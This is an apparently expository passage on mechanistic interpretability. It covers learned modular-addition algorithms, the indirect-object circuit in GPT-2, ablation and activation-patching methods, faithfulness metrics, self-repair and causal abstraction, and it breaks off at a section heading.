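# Can mechanistic interpretability support reliable claims about learned algorithms? A comparison with other ways of understanding AI systems

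## What it means to say that a network has learned an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers and operations inside it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers that training adjusts, example by example, until the outputs suit some task. People write the training procedure, but not the procedure that the finished network follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), starts from this gap between specifying how a model learns and knowing what it has learned.

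The most ambitious claims in mechanistic interpretability are that a network has learned a particular algorithm, meaning the sequence of intermediate steps by which the trained network gets from input to output. Such a claim would be valuable if true. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can behave identically while one relies on a sound general method and the other on a brittle shortcut. The difference shows only on inputs where the shortcut fails, and someone who knew the algorithm could predict those inputs. But a plausible account of a network's internals is easier to produce than to verify. What evidence would such a claim need, and could less laborious kinds of study do as well?

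Several other ways of understanding a network take less work than mechanistic interpretability. Black-box evaluation uses only the model's outputs. Probing trains a small classifier to predict some property from the network's activations. With a language model, researchers can also read what it writes about its own reasoning. They can also study which data the model was trained on and when each ability appeared during training.

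### Inside a transformer

A network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The network uses them to compute activations for each input, so the activations change with the input.

Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each list passes through a series of layers, and every layer adds to its numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

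Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: for each token it computes how much to take from the other tokens, mixes what stands there in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the stream. An MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by one matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the classic version the nonlinear function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. Write h₀ for the embedding, and the residual stream after layer L is

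h_L = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L),

leaving aside a rescaling step that most transformers include. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask what one head put into it, or take that contribution out and let the rest of the computation run. At the end a last matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each possible output. The highest score marks the model's preferred answer.

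### Three levels and a ladder

A full list of a network's weights is useless as an explanation, even though it is in one sense a complete account of the network. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing any information-processing system: what it computes, by what procedure, and in what physical material. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild doing the same arithmetic match at the first level and differ at the other two. For a neural network, the three levels are its input-output behaviour, its learned algorithm, and the weights and activations that carry out the algorithm.

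The same algorithm can be realised in different ways. For example, swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, along with all their connections, changes the realisation but not the algorithm, which is harmless. Different algorithms can also produce the same outputs on a set of inputs. This is more troublesome, because observing the outputs on those inputs can't show which algorithm the network is using.

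It helps to arrange the things people say about a network by how much evidence each of them needs:

1. The network behaves in a certain way. Its outputs on a sample of inputs are enough to support this, for that sample.
2. Certain information is decodable inside it. A probe has to predict the information from the activations, on inputs that nobody used to train the probe.
3. A certain part has a causal role. Someone has to intervene, which means changing the part on purpose and observing a change in the output.
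4. The network runs a certain algorithm. Each step needs a counterpart among the activations, the counterparts must depend on one another as the steps do, and the evidence must exclude other algorithms that fit the same observations.
5. It runs that algorithm on every input in a stated range. No sample will do here. Either someone checks all the inputs or someone proves the general statement.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter ladder, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. The paper's example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable at that layer. This does not show that the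 layer computes refusal, since something in an earlier layer may drive both the activations and the refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. But this may not be *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not survive a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the refusals. Counterfactual claims concern single cases, such as what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a specific prompt with which it complied.

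Claims about algorithms imply many counterfactuals, because an algorithm determines what would follow if the value at any of its steps were different. Joshi and colleagues think that researchers often draw stronger conclusions than their evidence supports. For example, researchers usually show that removing a circuit (a set of parts and connections that supposedly produces a behaviour) changes the outputs on the prompts they tried, then conclude that the network produces the behaviour through that particular circuit.

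### A network that adds on a clock

A small network that performs modular addition has become a standard test case for such claims. Modular addition wraps around, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. That procedure does not come naturally to a network that receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, with nothing to indicate that 9 is larger than 5. Here is another procedure. Put the hours on a circle, 30° apart, so that 9 sits at 270° and 5 at 150°. Add the angles to get 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock. To read off the answer, give every candidate c the score

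cos(30° × (9 + 5 − c)).

For c = 2 this is the cosine of 360°, which is 1. For c = 3 it is the cosine of 330°, about 0.87. The right answer scores highest, but the small margin is a problem when the network's arithmetic is only approximate. Adding a second cosine that turns five times as fast, cos(150° × (9 + 5 − c)), widens the margin. It gives 1 for c = 2 again, but −0.87 for c = 3, so the totals are now 2 and 0. The next-highest totals are 1, for c = 4 and c = 12. More frequencies can widen the gap further, because all the cosines equal 1 only at the right answer.

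Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, argue that their network found this method without help. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, with inputs of the form "a b =". It has a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The training set held 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered the training pairs perfectly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

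The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues propose has three steps. Let w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the frequency. First, the embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b likewise. Second, the attention heads and the MLP layer combine these by the school identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Third, the output matrices compute for every candidate c

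cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

and add up the results for several frequencies. The third step needs nothing beyond fixed weights, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the input.

The researchers first found a pattern in the embedding matrix. A Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence of numbers into waves, shows that the matrix has appreciable strength at only six of 56 possible frequencies. Five of these (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) matter later in the network. This evidence is still low on the ladder, since the network may not use a pattern in its weights. The next piece of evidence is stronger because it concerns how the parts fit together. The matrix that leads from neurons to scores is made of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, to within 0.55 per cent of its size. When the researchers measured the neurons' combined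 activity along those ten directions, they found the waves expected from the second step, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation. Single neurons also fit the pattern, though less completely. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in one frequency explains over 85 per cent of the neuron's variation.

The researchers then intervened on the network and measured its loss, a penalty that falls to zero when the network puts all its confidence on right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that blind guessing among 113 answers would give.

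This is about as good as evidence for a learned algorithm gets, and it reaches the fourth rung in most respects. The network improves when one keeps only the part the explanation covers, which supports the explanation because that part does the useful computation. But the improvement also suggests that the network does something else, slightly harmful, that the explanation leaves out. The formula does not account for about 15 per cent of the neurons and 5 per cent of the variation in the scores. For the fifth rung, the range is small enough to test every pair, and Nanda and colleagues computed the test loss on every pair outside the training set. This establishes what the network answers across the range, but not that the approximate formula describes how it gets every one of those answers.

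The explanation gained some further support by revealing changes during training that the outputs hid. Knowing which frequencies the finished network relies on, the researchers measured how much its performance depended on them at each point in training. Up to about 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers, and the five frequencies played no part. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the trigonometric mechanism developed while the loss stayed flat on both the training and test pairs. Test performance jumped afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar structure in a very different kind of model, an image-generating network trained on pictures of modular sums, which encodes them as periodic features and combines these using the same identities.

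### The same sums by way of a pizza

A few months after the first of these results, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described another way to do the sum. The paper calls the earlier method the "clock". The other method starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

On a clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, as does the midpoint of 8 and 6. The midpoint of 11 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. All three pairs sum to 2 on the clock, and all three midpoints fall on the line through the centre from 1 to 7. Each possible sum has its own line, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is nearest to. The region nearest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, which is why the algorithm is called the pizza algorithm.

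The score for a candidate c comes out as

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which makes some sums harder than others. This distance is 0.87 for 8 + 6 and 0.5 for 9 + 5. For 10 + 4 it is zero, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the dial and their midpoint is the centre, so every candidate scores zero. The clock does not have this problem, but the pizza uses simpler operations. The clock must multiply one input by another, which attention can do, whereas the pizza needs only an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

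Zhong and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention held constant so that it could not multiply, and both kinds learned the task. In their example with constant attention, the score of the correct answer depended heavily on the gap between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. When they reduced the embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in that network's scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. One circle gave only 32.8 per cent accuracy and three gave 91.4 per cent, because each circle fails on different pairs and the others can compensate. The example with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent accuracy with three circles, and its scores for correct answers hardly depended on the gap. Other runs produced several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel,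 or solutions with no circles.

Later work has cast doubt on whether the two networks learned different algorithms for the same behaviour. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, treating all the neurons that share a frequency as one group. In both the supposed clock and the pizza, the inputs to those neurons traced out a flat disc of midpoints. They found the same pattern across hundreds of networks that they trained themselves, and concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) go further, describing clocks and pizzas as two low-level versions of a single procedure, an approximate form of the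 Chinese remainder theorem (a way of recovering a number from its remainders on division by several others).

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied the test that separates clocks from pizzas by how much the correct score depends on the gap between a and b. The original clock had a value of 0.85 and the original pizza 0.17, while the newer networks all fell between 0.976 and 0.990, well on the clock's side. This need not contradict the finding about discs, which concerns what goes into the neurons, whereas this test concerns the final scores. Two networks may agree on one measurement and differ on the other. Whether they then "run the same algorithm" depends in part on how coarse a description one accepts.

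Whichever side of that dispute is right, a network can behave the same way while using different algorithms. In the training run that Nanda and colleagues studied, the network gave the same correct answers to the same training pairs for thousands of passes while its method changed from a memorised table to trigonometry, so nobody could have detected the change from those answers alone.

### When such a claim is rigorous

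Here, a claim about a learned algorithm counts as rigorous if it meets five conditions. First, some observation that someone could actually make would count against it. Second, it specifies the inputs and the network or networks for which it is supposed to hold. Third, it is better supported than rival explanations, including dull ones such as a lookup table or a chance pattern. Fourth, it holds up when the work is repeated from other random starting points and by other researchers. Fifth, it includes an error estimate that covers both how far the explanation departs from the network and how uncertain that measurement is.

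The modular-addition work does well on most of these. If removing the key frequencies had made no difference, that would have counted against the claim. The claim covers 12,769 pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues report broadly similar results for other depths, amounts of training data and prime moduli, and they say how much variation their formulas leave unexplained, although the detailed figures come from one main network. The work is weaker at ruling out rival algorithms. When they reported in 2023 that the clock formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the scores, nobody had yet described the pizza algorithm, and such a figure is weaker evidence than it appears until one knows how well rival formulas fit. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the clock's terms explained 81 per cent of the variation in scores generated from a pure pizza formula, and the pizza's terms did equally well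 on scores from a pure clock formula, so explaining 80 per cent of the variation would not rule out either algorithm.

Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism again across runs and under small disturbances. It is predictive if it specifies in advance what the model will do in conditions that nobody has yet tried. The first two criteria closely match "can fail" and "repeats", and prediction helps a claim beat its rivals. In one of their examples, a translation model's training data contained only male doctors, and one of its neurons is active whenever the model produces a masculine word. The neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". Both readings hold up on every sentence that resembles the training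 data, so deciding between them requires a different test, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

Their list does not explicitly require an error estimate, which matters because nearly all explanations of networks are approximate. Lee and colleagues also rate four families of method against their three standards, and none passes all three. Probing clearly passes on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the other two, while attention maps, which show how much each token draws on the others, fail all three. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement rather than experimental results.

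Barez and colleagues propose evaluating explanations on five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness is how well the importance that a method assigns to a part agrees with the effect of intervening on it. Completeness is how much of the behaviour, or of the activations, the explanation recovers. Stability is whether results hold across random seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs, and causal validity is whether the parts named are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. They propose to measure the fifth dimension, human interpretability, experimentally, as the difference in how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation. Under their protocol, researchers first fix the model, the layers and the behaviour to be studied. They must also compare the results with baselines such as random directions, and report all five results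 along with the failures.

Much of this overlaps with the five conditions above. Stability corresponds to repetition, completeness is one part of an error estimate, and fixing the scope means naming the range. The main difference is whether people must be able to understand the explanation. An explanation can be true of a network but too intricate for anyone to follow, or easy to follow but false, so it seems better to treat legibility as a separate question from rigour. Legibility still matters, because a claim that no one can follow is also hard to check. The baselines in the protocol compare one method with another, and a method can comfortably beat random directions even if there is a competing explanation that no one has found yet, as there was for the clock. Barez and colleagues also warn that their thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration against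 experience.

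## What removing and swapping internal parts can show

Most causal evidence about learned algorithms comes from interventions, such as the deletions that Nanda and colleagues made in their modular-addition network. Interventions are harder to interpret in a language model, where the same parts serve many tasks and the result depends on what the researcher substitutes for the removed part.

### Ablation and patching

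An ablation replaces a part's output with a value that should contain no useful information for the rest of the network. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average output over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation uses the part's output on another input.

The choice of ablation method can change whether a part appears to matter. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every input and a later layer subtracts the 5 again. The neuron carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero disrupts later computation. Mean and resample ablation leave it at 5, so nothing changes. But these methods can't detect a contribution that stays the same across the reference inputs. For example, if every reference prompt calls for a name as the next word, averaging a head's output removes the information about which name to produce but keeps the signal that a name should come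 next. Resampling also brings in information from the input that supplied the replacement, which can push the model towards a particular wrong answer.

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen pair of prompts. Take the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A corrupted prompt keeps the sentence but uses three unrelated names, so that no name is clearly right. The experiment then has three steps:

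1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt again, replacing one part's activation with the one saved from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the score of the right answer falls.

The researcher can also do the reverse by running the corrupted prompt, inserting one activation from the clean run, and measuring how much this restores the right answer.

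The two directions support different conclusions. If replacing a part's activation in the clean run ruins the answer, the part was necessary on those prompts, with that replacement value. If putting its clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, the part was sufficient, given what the rest of the network was doing. Neither conclusion implies the other. A part is necessary but not sufficient when the answer also depends on another part. If two parts can each produce the answer alone, both are sufficient but neither is necessary, and removing them one at a time leaves the answer unchanged. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the part does nothing.

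The same reasoning applies to whole circuits. A circuit is sufficient for a task if the model still performs well after everything outside the circuit is ablated, and at least part of the circuit is necessary if ablating the whole circuit makes performance collapse. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that inserting a circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run is a looser test of sufficiency. The clean information can leave the circuit and reach the output through connections outside it.

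Patching a whole head changes the input of everything after it, so it does not reveal which later part used the head. Path patching isolates one connection, from a sender (an attention head) to a receiver (another head's input, or the final residual stream). The researcher first saves the activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, then runs the clean prompt with every attention head frozen at its clean value except the sender, which gets its corrupted value. The MLP layers recompute as usual. The researcher records the value that reaches the receiver when only the sender is changed, inserts it into the receiver in a final clean run with nothing else frozen, and measures the change in the output. A large change shows that the connection matters for these prompts, but not what information it carries.

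### The circuit for indirect objects

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model has to name the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3 per cent of the time.

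A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 heads in seven classes carry out this procedure.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
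| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of the word "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they draw on |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly copy names once the name movers are gone |

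The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output. Path patching from each head to the final scores picked out three heads, the name movers, that strongly favoured the right name. These heads drew mostly on the position of "Mary", and further tests suggested that they copy whatever name they draw on. In a simulation in which each head drew on a single name, that name was among the top five predictions over 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers then looked for the earlier heads that determine which position the name movers draw on. They found the S-inhibition heads, and from there traced the circuit back to the heads that detect the repetition.

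They also tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name itself or its position. To separate the two, they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. With random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the original name but the position information reversed, it fell to −0.99, meaning the model now gave the wrong name the higher logit. Both kinds of information matter, but the heads seem to pass on mainly position.

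### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(X) is the average logit difference after mean-ablating every head outside X. They computed the mean activations separately for each sentence template, using sentences with three unrelated names, to preserve the grammar.

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the model, so the gap between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. The gap was 0.46, which means the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's score of 3.56.

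Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. If a model has two separate mechanisms that can each do the job, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful, but it leaves out half the story. The remedy is to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and see whether they still match. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K means C without K. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets that they built step by step to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and the classes gave small gaps. The deliberate search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original score. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test.

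Minimality asks whether every head earns its place. For each head v there should be some subset K whose removal makes v important, so that

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. Take the two previous-token heads. With one of them already gone, the circuit scored 2.28, and removing the other brought it down to 1.31. Every head made a difference of at least 1 per cent of the full model's score for some choice of K. This is a lenient standard, since the researcher may choose K separately for each head and 1 per cent is not much.

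A comparison in the same paper shows why faithfulness is not enough. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But it diverged from the model when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, while the larger circuit stayed close. Both circuits did about equally badly under the deliberate search.

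The 26 heads are also less self-sufficient than the 87 per cent figure might suggest, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running. Removing every MLP layer after the first made the model fail the task. Wang and colleagues therefore explain how attention heads move information around the sentence, but explain little about what the rest of the network contributes.

The account did predict that the model would make more errors if the right name was also repeated, as it should if it finds the answer by rejecting repeated names. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which repeats the right name, raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. Repeating the other name again instead lowered it to 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit. But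 the prediction could have failed, and it concerned sentences unlike those used to develop the explanation.

### One circuit, many scores

Faithfulness is usually reported as a single percentage, which depends on more than the circuit. Many researchers subtract the score that remains when they ablate everything, so that 0 means no better than a fully ablated model and 1 means as good as the full model:

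normalised faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated).

In an invented example, the full model scores 3.0 and the circuit scores 2.6. If the fully ablated model scores 0.2, the result is 2.4/2.8, or 0.86. If another ablation method gives the fully ablated model a score of 1.5, the result is 1.1/1.5, or 0.73, even though the circuit is the same. For simplicity, the example keeps the circuit's raw score fixed, but in practice it would usually change as well.

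Baselines in real experiments move like this. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it got about a third of the answers right, as a random guesser would. Under resample ablation it got none right, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Faithfulness scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit, whose logit difference was far larger than the full model's. A circuit like this reproduces the direction of the model's preference but omits whatever limits its strength.

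Miller and colleagues surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the indirect-object circuit while varying the details:

- Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested whole heads. Cutting connections instead gave substantially higher scores. With the token positions that the circuit specifies, the typical score was well over 100 per cent, and this was the test that best matched the original hypothesis.
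- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of respecting the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered the scores.
- The order of the two names in the opening clause mattered, and so did the number of sentences behind each average.

The result also depended on whether scores were averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model scores 4 and the circuit 3 on one prompt, and the model scores 0.5 and the circuit 1 on another. Averaging the scores first gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores first. Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first and got much higher figures. They also found that scores varied widely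 between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore have a good average while scoring much higher than the model on some prompts and much lower on others. Later statistical tests of circuits address a related question, whether a score is better than chance would produce.

Even when a model's algorithm is known, different ablation methods can give different answers about which parts matter. Miller and colleagues studied this in tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection looks essential under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but dispensable under resampling, which preserves it. Earlier work had graded three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit implied by zero ablation,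 although the methods themselves used resampling or approximated it, and none recovered that circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues made all three methods work on connections and graded them against the circuit implied by resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

So the choice of ablation helps define what a circuit explains. Under zero ablation, this includes how the model comes to output a name at all, whereas under mean ablation that is taken as given and the circuit explains only how the model chooses between names. This does not make circuit claims arbitrary, but a score such as "87 per cent faithful" means little unless the procedure used to measure it is also reported.

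### When later layers compensate

Removing a part can also change what the others do. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, though they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off and so encourages redundancy.

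McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which counts against dropout as a general explanation. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 prompts about facts. A layer's direct effect is what the layer alone adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is how far that score falls when researchers remove the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer might also break later ones. When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

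Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single heads and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found such repair in several families of models, though the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair is a side effect of the rescaling step before the output, not a backup system. That step divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the step magnifies whatever remains.

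Rushing and Nanda answer this worry by arguing that finding a circuit only requires knowing whether a part matters, not exactly how much. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, and repair is mostly incomplete, so the important ones should still stand out. This is reasonable for ordinary text but less reassuring for the narrow tasks that most circuit studies examine. The name movers are among the most important heads in the indirect-object circuit, yet removing them barely reduced performance. Rushing and Nanda accept that repair can be complete on some narrow tasks. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which distorts the rescaling most, or holding the rescaling fixed. They also recommend using path patching to limit the side effects.

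Measuring only direct effects would avoid the problem of repair, but a layer's direct effect can include material that the next layer erases. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied models running normally, with nothing removed. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer before it had just written to the residual stream, and it reversed more when the earlier layer had written more. GPT-2, on which researchers developed many of these methods, did not show this pattern, so it may be a poor guide to newer models.

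### When a patch opens a dormant pathway

Researchers often want to patch something smaller than an attention head, such as a single direction in the activations that might represent one concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can change the output as predicted without affecting the mechanism the network normally uses.

For example, suppose a toy network turns an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output always equals x, and it comes from the third number. The first number also equals x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. A researcher could run the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patch in a value from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5), changing only the direction in which the first two numbers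 rise by equal amounts. Along that direction, the pair (1, 0) has the component (0.5, 0.5), and the pair (5, 0) has (2.5, 2.5). Replacing the first component with the second turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch took information from a number that has no effect on the output and used it to change a second number that is otherwise always zero. This changed the output exactly as if the researcher had found where the network keeps its input, but the third number, which determines the output on every real input, never changed. Patching either of the first two numbers alone would have exposed the problem, because neither patch changes the output.

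Makelov and colleagues conclude only that a successful patch needs further evidence that the network ordinarily uses the patched direction, not that patching directions is useless. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers explanations most people would consider good. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The reply gives reason to expect the problem less often, but the toy network still shows that it is possible.

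Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that activation patching relies on unstated assumptions, including that the chosen parts account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not open dormant ones, and that the score measures the property of interest. They want papers to state such assumptions and test at least one of them. None of the ten papers they examined had a section that did so. They picked those papers by hand, and their larger check of 30 papers relied on titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither count therefore shows how common the omission is, but the argument for disclosure does not depend on the counts.

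### When a causal part has the wrong label

Even if a part affects the output, its name may misdescribe what it does. Induction heads are named for continuing repeated sequences. After "A B … A", they raise the score of "B". In the indirect-object circuit, induction heads draw on "went", the word after the first "John", but the model does not output "went" next. Later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". Similarly, Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed, so "backup" describes their behavior only in one family of sentences.

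The remedy is to vary one property at a time. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name appeared in a different position. This had at least 88 per cent of the effect of making the same replacement in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect. This is much better evidence that the heads signal position than ablation could provide, because ablation removes the name and the position together.

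A similar mistake affects claims about where a model stores facts. In causal tracing, a researcher adds noise to the words naming an athlete, for example, so that the model no longer gives the right sport. The researcher then restores the clean activation at one layer at a time to see where the right answer returns. Such experiments had pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network, which suggested editing the weights there to change a fact. But in 2023 Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues found that tracing results gave no useful guide to which layer was best to edit when replacing an old fact with a new one. Editing often worked well in layers where tracing did not locate the fact. In one variant of the editing task, tracing results were related to editing success, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better.

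The tracing measurements still hold, since restoring those activations did bring the answer back. But an activation can carry a fact that an earlier layer retrieved, and an edit can succeed anywhere it overrides that information on its way to the output. Saying that a layer stores a fact therefore goes beyond the experimental result that restoring the layer brings the fact back, because it makes a further claim about the layer's role. Testing that claim requires predicting how a particular swap will change the output, as researchers do when they use interchange interventions to test the steps of a proposed algorithm.

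## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

In an interchange intervention, the researcher starts with a proposed algorithm and replaces the value at one step with the value that step would have on a different input. The researcher works out what the algorithm would then output, makes the same swap inside the network, and checks whether the network gives that output. Activation patching swaps values in the same way, but researchers mostly use it to test whether the network still gives the right answer. An interchange intervention tests for a particular output worked out in advance from the algorithm, often one that is the right answer to neither input.

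### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind such tests. The theory requires an algorithm written as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and a map from those variables to the network. The map gives each variable a location, such as a group of neurons or a direction in the residual stream, and a rule for reading the variable's value from the activations there.

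The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two procedures always agree. One is to intervene on the network and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. The other is to translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm. In symbols, for every input x and every intervention i that the map covers,

τ(N[i](x)) = A[ω(i)](x),

where N is the network, A is the algorithm, τ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions.

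The theory leaves open which interventions to try. If a researcher set an activation to an arbitrary number, it would be unclear which value of the algorithm's variable that number represented. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by taking the activation from a run on a known input, for which the algorithm determines the variable's value.

### Adding three numbers

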